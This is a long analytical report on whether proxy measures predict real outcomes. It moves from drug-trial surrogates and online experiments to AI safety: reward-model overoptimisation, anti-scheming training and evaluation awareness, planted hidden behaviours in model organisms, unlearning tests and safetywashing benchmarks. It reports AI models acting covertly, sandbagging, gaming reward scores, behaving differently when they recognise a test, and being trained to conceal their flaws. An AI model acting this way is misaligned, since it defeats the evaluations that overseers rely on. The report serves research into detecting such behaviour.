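A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows that a surrogate can also mislead when many patients are missing from the measurement. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on the placebo. The trial's researchers nevertheless called the drug an effective treatment for arrhythmia. At week six, they had found severe arrhythmias in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could examine (8%) and 13 of the 34 placebo patients (38%). But half the lorcainide group was missing from this comparison, and the patients with the worst rhythms may have been among the dead. Someone evaluating an AI filter would make a similar mistake by measuring behaviour only among the users who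 remain after the filter has driven the most determined ones to another service.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have generalised too far from CAST by applying its result to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 flecainide patients, whose rhythm disturbances began above the ventricles, with 154 patients from a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence of safety because the groups were small and the treatment was not randomised. Still, a surrogate that fails in one group of patients won't necessarily fail in every other group.

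### Why blood pressure held up

Blood pressure could have failed in the same way, since a drug might lower it and still damage the heart or brain by another route. The FDA came to trust it because of stroke trials, in which the variety of drugs mattered as much as the number of trials. Diuretics make the kidneys remove more salt and water, while calcium-channel blockers relax the blood vessels, and the two have different side effects. If strokes fall with both, lower pressure is a more likely explanation than a separate benefit of each drug. Flecainide and encainide, by contrast, act on the heart in much the same way, so consistent results from the two would have been less informative. The stroke trials support using blood pressure to evaluate new drugs that work by lowering it, but they don't rule out an unusual side effect in one of those drugs.

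Regulators also use viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, when they approve HIV drugs. The biological argument for this surrogate is unusually strong because the virus causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying. But viral load is suitable only for drugs that act on the virus. A drug that treats an AIDS-related infection could save lives without changing viral load.

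### Accelerated approval

The FDA sometimes accepts less evidence than this. Since 1992, its accelerated approval route has allowed drugs for serious conditions onto the market if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For example, a cancer drug may qualify by shrinking tumours before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the company fails to confirm it.

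*SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) counts 31 cancer drugs that have lost an accelerated approval, 25 of them since 2020, along with nine drugs for other conditions. One well-known withdrawal was bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer, which the FDA had approved because it delayed tumour growth. Between 2023 and 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that raised its requirements, including an expectation that the confirmatory trial be under way by the time of approval.

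We can't calculate how often surrogates fail from the number of withdrawals alone. We would also need to know how many drugs the FDA approved this way, and how many of those still on the market have improved survival or quality of life. A drug can keep its approval for years without evidence that it does either. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* gives the example of eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved it in 2016 after a small trial found a slight increase in a muscle protein, and later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed that patients benefited.

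The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tried to validate surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. A drug's effect on the surrogate was therefore usually a poor guide to how much longer patients would live, though the drugs may still have extended life.

A regulator may also accept a surrogate despite evidence against it. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' clinical results in the main trials.

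### Forecasting nine years of employment

The job-training study by Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a forecast, on GAIN, a programme with known long-term results. GAIN helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who were not eligible for the programme's additional services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

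Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to employment over the full nine years. They applied this relationship to the early data from Riverside. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

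| Quarters of Riverside data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the true effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. The programme's effect was big at first but faded. The index accounted for this because early employment at the other sites only partly predicted later employment.

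With one quarter of data, however, the index was much too low. Its standard error was only 0.3 points, so the usual confidence interval would have run from about 0.5 to 1.7 and missed the true value. An evaluator at the time could not have known that one quarter was too few and six were enough, and Athey and colleagues could check this only because they had the long-term results. Among people with the same background and the same first-quarter record, participants' long-term employment was still 5.2 points higher than the control group's, so Prentice's criterion failed. With six quarters of records, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

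The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of early data. People in Riverside had long-term employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early record. The forecast may still have been accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when we subtract one arm from the other. The outcome was also easier to forecast because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average.

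The forecast's accuracy depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

The index has been less accurate elsewhere. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied it to nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. On average, it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the short-term data left out some of the ways the programmes helped. They found no sign that the bias was smaller when the forecasting model predicted people's outcomes more accurately.

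*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the opposite error, in which hidden confounding makes surrogate estimates too high. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a website heavily both this week and next year. A forecast based on their behaviour will then exaggerate the long-term value of a change that increases use this week. Since the bias can go either way, an evaluator can't correct for it by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

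### Two weeks instead of two months at Netflix

Online companies can test surrogates on many more interventions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms. These contained 1,098 test arms, each of which gave a random group of members a changed version of the service. For each arm, Zhang and colleagues used the first 14 days of an outcome to forecast its average over 63 days. The conclusion from the forecast agreed with the conclusion from the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

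This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. Predicting "no significant effect" every time would have been right for all of those arms. The 95% may also be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, which implies that forecasts and results disagreed on at least 7.5% of the arms.

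For every 100 arms with a significant improvement at 63 days, a team following the forecast would have launched 65, along with about 17 others that showed no significant improvement. None of the arms chosen this way was significantly harmful.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix can accept missing a third of its good changes because shorter experiments leave time to run more experiments. Running about 53% more would make up the loss. This argument is reasonable when each launch brings a small gain and mistakes do little harm, but it would be a poor one for AI safeguards if one bad launch could cause more harm than many good ones prevent.

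Netflix also had an easier forecasting problem than most safety evaluators. Its surrogate was an early reading of the outcome itself, since the first 14 days counted towards the 63-day average, and its experiments were all of one kind. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that before Netflix later adopted a new composite measure, researchers also checked it on 123 past experiments, chosen for their similarity to those in which the company planned to use it.

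### When short-run and long-run effects differ

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

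There is little systematic public evidence on how well surrogates have performed in online experiments, and long-running experiments are not typical. Teams usually stop an experiment when the early results are very bad, so companies know less about how well surrogates predict harm than about how well they predict benefit. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the companies' experience to AI safety.

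Some of the known reversals also involved changes that closely resemble safeguards. Facebook removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. If a chatbot safeguard annoys people at first and earns their trust later, a two-week experiment could lead a company to remove it.

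Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiments, so a measure that works for notifications may be misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. A surrogate can also stop predicting the real outcome once a team tries to improve it. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that morning, but this would give people no new reason to use the product on day 60.

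Even a large collection of past experiments can make a useless surrogate look good. Random assignment sometimes produces a treatment group that is slightly more active than the control group, which raises both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome. Across many experiments with small true effects, the two estimated effects will therefore be correlated, even if none of the tested changes had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to randomly split each experiment's users and estimate the effect on the measure in one half and on the outcome in the other. The chance imbalances in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer create a false correlation.

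### What carries over to AI safety

The lessons from failures in these fields apply to AI more readily than the lessons from successes. CAST alone shows that a plausible mechanism and a large effect on the measure do not guarantee a benefit, and this applies outside cardiology too. The successes of blood pressure and the Netflix forecast depended on outcome data from many similar interventions, so they do not directly support an AI measure that lacks such data.

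Some AI developers could collect this evidence for common outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies may face the same forecasting problem when they change a chatbot's model or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). A company could use complaints in the first two weeks to forecast complaints over six months, and keep a few experiments running for the full six months to check the forecasts. The workshop's participants thought even a few long experiments were very valuable for evaluating a surrogate, although building one from experiments alone takes many more. Developers can't run such checks for harms as rare as completed attacks.

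Another difference is that attackers try to get around filters, whereas heart patients and Netflix members have no reason to defeat a drug or a recommendation algorithm. A relationship between test scores and harm that held last year may not hold once attackers have changed their methods. AI models can also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise a test and may behave differently in it. The closest parallel in online experiments is the team that sends notifications to raise a metric, but the company can tell its own staff to stop.

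## Laboratory experiments in which the true outcome is known

In laboratory experiments, AI researchers can set the true outcome in advance instead of waiting for it. They might let one model's scores define what a good answer is, or train a particular flaw into a model, and then check how closely a proxy measure tracks the outcome they set. These experiments show how proxies fail in much more detail than a drug trial could. However, the true outcome is artificial, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply elsewhere.

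### Pushing a score too far

Developers often train chatbots to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer pushes this score as high as possible. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true outcome. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

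They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues found a formula for each curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The average gold score R is then

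best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think that the extra answers had helped.

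Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the true score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

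One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy in this case had 12 million parameters.

| Number of answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
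| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked a much worse one and gave it a much higher score. The gold score later recovered on this riddle, because single questions are noisy and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. The last row also shows a weakness in the design, because the gold model scored a pothole above a sponge, and few people would agree. Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy departs from another reward model, and they point out that any gap between the gold model and what people want adds to this difference.

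### What newer experiments add

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are very weak by current standards, but researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that skip the separate reward model and learn directly from people's choices between answers. Making answers longer is a well-known way to game such scores, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

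Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to find how much true improvement a developer can get from a given amount of data. For each proxy, they found where the gold score peaked with training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies with noise-free training labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones.

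This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, and by this formula, repeating the gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That number is uncertain, because a formula using log M without the square root fits the smallest proxy almost as well and gives 150 million. Under either formula, collecting more data is an expensive way to make a proxy safe to optimise against. Aouad and colleagues also show mathematically that the amount of optimisation a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the data behind it.

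Another remedy is to stop from time to time, collect fresh ratings of the new answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into k rounds should raise the final gold score by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also says that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

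The true score doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every score by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer always gives the best one. The paper also cites theoretical work in which the true score can fall from the start, or fall and then improve. A developer therefore can't assume that a little optimisation is always safe, and needs to know whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

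### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four categories, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the truth plus random error, the cases with the highest scores will tend to have lucky errors as well as good true values. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected true value moves away from the average by only a fraction of the distance that the proxy does:

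Var(truth) ÷ (Var(truth) + Var(error))

Suppose a developer tests many versions of a filter, which let through 10% of attacks on average, and picks the one with the lowest measured rate, 4%. If true differences and noise contribute equally to the spread of results, we should expect half of the measured advantage to be real, so the chosen filter would let through 7%, which is still better than average. Noise of this kind reduces the gain from selection but can't reverse it, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the falling gold scores must have another cause, or that the errors had a different distribution.

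El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. If a few cases have enormous errors, a search for the highest score will mostly find those cases. In safety testing, a developer would then learn little about the cases that matter most from a filter's average error on typical prompts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to errors that depend on the true value.

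*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches cases unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens it to extrapolation, and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that raters saw, so a reward model learns to prefer length, and the chatbot then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues thought that extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible for the fall in their gold scores. In surrogate-endpoint terms, the old data and the new cases are no longer comparable. Testing the proxy again on ordinary cases won't reveal the problem, so an evaluator has to test it on the outputs that optimisation produced.

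In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the true outcome are correlated, but the intervention changes the proxy without acting on the cause of that correlation. Informative answers may be both longer and better, for example, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. A company that sends notifications to raise activity on day 7 makes the same mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a recent case where an automatic search rewrote the instructions for a model that looks for defects. One change raised the agreement between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to copy the wording of the reference explanations, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

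In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims responds to the measure. In the usual example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an attacker may learn which phrases a filter blocks and avoid them. The model under test could also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover this case, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models were.

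### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, shows how a model's awareness that it is being tested can complicate the assessment of a safety intervention. A scheming model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The study used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. The intervention trained models to reason about written principles against scheming before they acted. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

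But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers compared the models' behaviour with and without such reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), reasoning about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, but the researchers could not determine how much.

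A simple equation shows why this is difficult. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, u its rate of covert actions in tests it doesn't recognise, and t its rate in tests it does. The measured rate is

(1 − a) × u + a × t

A developer mainly wants to know u, since real use is not a test. The training may have lowered u, or it may have raised a and left u unchanged. Suppose that the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that every test tempts it equally. Then a rise in a could explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4% only if the training made the model recognise about 97% of the tests it previously missed, which seems like a lot. But if the model would always have acted covertly in 13% of the tests and never in the others, it would need to recognise only those tempting tests, and they may well be the ones that look most artificial. A researcher therefore can't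 tell from the overall rate of evaluation awareness whether the training lowered u, and would need to know which tests the model recognised.

The evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that statements about being tested had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. This doesn't contradict the anti-scheming result, because the models and tests were different, but we can't apply that result to every model. The same paper also cites an experiment in which models were trained on documents about how safety evaluations work. They then scored as safer on benchmarks without ever mentioning a test in their reasoning, so counting such remarks can underestimate the problem.

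An intervention can therefore improve a safety measure by changing how the model responds to the test, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. This is similar to the first route to the surrogate paradox, since the intervention changes the relationship between measure and outcome in a way the measure doesn't show. Comparing scores before and after training does not remove the problem, because the training itself changed how the model responds to the test. The developer also can't avoid the problem by choosing an intervention unrelated to scheming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a large rise in stated awareness after reinforcement learning meant only to make a model more capable.

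### Models with a planted flaw

The anti-scheming researchers could see what a model did in each test but not what it would do elsewhere. Other researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model so that they know what an auditor should find. They call the result a model organism, after the animals used to study disease. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when flaws arise naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about them and struggle to control for other differences between models.

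In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming more sceptical of AI regulation when the user mentions a specific law. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

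An automated investigator, itself a language model, questioned each of the 56 models and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if a third model judged any of the guesses correct. With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool used another model to write many varied text openings for the flawed model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that alters the flawed model's internal activity to make it more honest. That tool reduced the rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model often reported faults it did not have.

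Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. For example, one tool correctly pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Whether a tool produces relevant evidence is thus another intermediate measure, and in this experiment it did not reliably predict whether the audit succeeded.

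The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. With the best tool overall, it found more than 80% of the flaws in models trained on documents, but in the hardest group no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A study that used only models trained on documents would have greatly overestimated how well the tools work.

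### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Natural flaws may differ from both kinds. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of it, so a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) tested this on 61 small models made with seven training techniques. Tools that read a model's internal activity often found less when the flawed examples were mixed into its normal training, which is more realistic. The results also varied a lot between techniques, even when the models showed the flaw equally strongly. The paper concludes that there is "substantial doubt" about using current model organisms to judge these tools.

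Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw in a model often damages the rest of it. They examined 80 released models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, these models kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. One had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked, so an auditor could learn little by talking to it.

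When Wang and colleagues retrained these models with a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. The pattern also held in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. The sample is small and involves only one tool, and a correlation can't show that the damage caused the tool to fail. But the result suggests that an artificial flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one.

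An evaluator therefore can't correct for the artificiality by lowering every detection rate. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still has its general abilities and writes naturally, and blending it partway back towards the original model if it doesn't. Blending removes one kind of damage, but it can't show that the flaw itself is realistic.

Supporters of planted flaws reasonably reply that the most worrying flaws may not exist yet. Researchers can build a model that hides its aims and recognises tests, whereas looking for natural flaws in current models may teach them little about future ones. Critics answer that such a model can test one specific prediction but is a poor source of general lessons. A middle course is to set up the conditions for a flaw without training the model on the flaw itself. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*,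 the training data showed a model agreeing only with users who were right, and the researchers then tested whether it also agreed with users who were wrong.

The critics are right about detection rates. AuditBench's 58.0% is an average over a particular mixture of training methods, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles the way flaws arise in a deployed model. The supporters have a stronger case for using these experiments to compare tools, provided that the comparison covers many kinds of planted flaw, because a tool that helps with only one kind has failed to generalise even within the laboratory.

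### Low scores after unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Researchers usually test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats a lower score as more successful forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) says the score reflects whether the model "has truly forgotten" the knowledge.

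In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two unlearning methods lowered the score of Zephyr, a small open model, to nearly 25%. After an attempt to recover the knowledge, the scores rose by 27 and 28 percentage points, so the models answered about half of the questions correctly. Models that unlearning had hardly changed gained almost nothing from the same attempt, so the attempt itself probably did not supply the answers. Much of the knowledge had probably stayed in the models even though the test had shown almost none.

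A low score on hazardous questions can also mean that unlearning has damaged the whole model. A third method reduced Zephyr's score on general questions to 26.3%, barely better than guessing. After the same recovery attempt, its score on hazardous questions rose by 17 points, but its general score also rose to 54.5%, so much of the hazardous-score increase came from the model regaining general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also found that two methods that brought hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance greatly reduced general knowledge. Many researchers report both scores, which can reveal this damage.

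Knowledge that the test misses is harder to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested the same unlearned models on three kinds of task based on the WMDP questions, and the conclusion about which methods worked could change drastically from one task to another. An average score can also hide knowledge that a model still has. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) found a strong correlation between a model's overall accuracy and a more detailed measure of what it knew, but some models remained proficient in particular areas despite their lower overall scores. The average would greatly overstate the protection against someone who needs only one of those areas.

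## Comparisons of models on safety benchmarks

Researchers can examine a safety benchmark by running it on dozens of existing models and checking which other scores its results correlate with. This is easier than building special models with known flaws. Two tests that rank the models in nearly the same order may measure the same property, even if the tests have different names. If tests with the same name rank the models differently, the name probably covers more than one property. These comparisons therefore help researchers assess construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its designers claim it measures.

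Comparisons of released models can't establish the effect of an intervention. The models differ in size, training data, developer and safety training all at once, so a correlation across them doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. For example, if larger models are better at mathematics and also refuse more dangerous requests, teaching one of them more mathematics still might not make it refuse more. The two scores being correlated are also usually both intermediate measures, and neither measures harm. Even with harm data for every model, a benchmark that separated large models from small ones might be useless for judging a new filter on one of them, as Schultzberg warns.

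### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks simply measure how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models, all long since superseded, and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differed most:

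capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ × (rescaled score of model i on test j)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
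|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
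| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. A developer could raise scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

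A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as the paper acknowledges, since a test that scored models by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used in unlearning research, has a strongly negative correlation. Developers can't improve this score by making a model more capable, but it still follows capability closely, because weaker models do well by knowing less.

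A measure can also mislead across models and yet work well for an intervention on one model. Ren and colleagues' example is calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. If a(c) is the model's accuracy on answers to which it gives confidence c, the score splits into two parts:

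Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c) × (1 − a(c))]

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose model A always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B always states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but it scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and ranks ahead of model A. If its developer teaches it to state 90% instead, its score falls to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration. In the real data, rankings of language models by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while rankings by calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

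Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to comparisons within one model, because developers are under pressure to raise popular scores by any means. That pressure is a good reason to distrust safety scores in a product announcement, but it doesn't count against an experiment that actually holds the model fixed.

Researchers have since found other safety measures that correlate only weakly with capability, or not at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty (whether a model states what it believes) from accuracy, and finds that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.24 between general capability and its safety score for eight models that operate phones.

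Models can also appear safe because they fail at harmful tasks rather than refuse them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task the model completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score, 0.89 out of 1. Its limited ability may have helped, but can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo scored even lower on a graduate-level science test and got only 0.35 for safety.

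### Tests with the same name

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent review of construct validity. The team searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, whereas Yu and colleagues' 210 were all safety benchmarks.

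In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "refusal" or "bias" and compared how they ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, which makes vague definitions more of a problem. Weak agreement doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because two tests may cover different parts of a broad concept.

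The evidence is clearer for BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The 2024 study had already found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the BBQ questions whose text makes the right answer clear. Two studies with different sets of models therefore suggest that BBQ accuracy largely reflects reasoning. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

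Combining several tests into one score can make it a worse measure of safety, because the tests may reward opposite behaviour. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares models' refusal of newly generated adversarial prompts with their average on nine existing safety tests. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. The refusal tests within the average agreed with the new prompts, but two content-moderation tests tended to rank models in the opposite order. Models that refused nearly everything produced little text for the moderation software to flag, and they scored poorly on these two tests.

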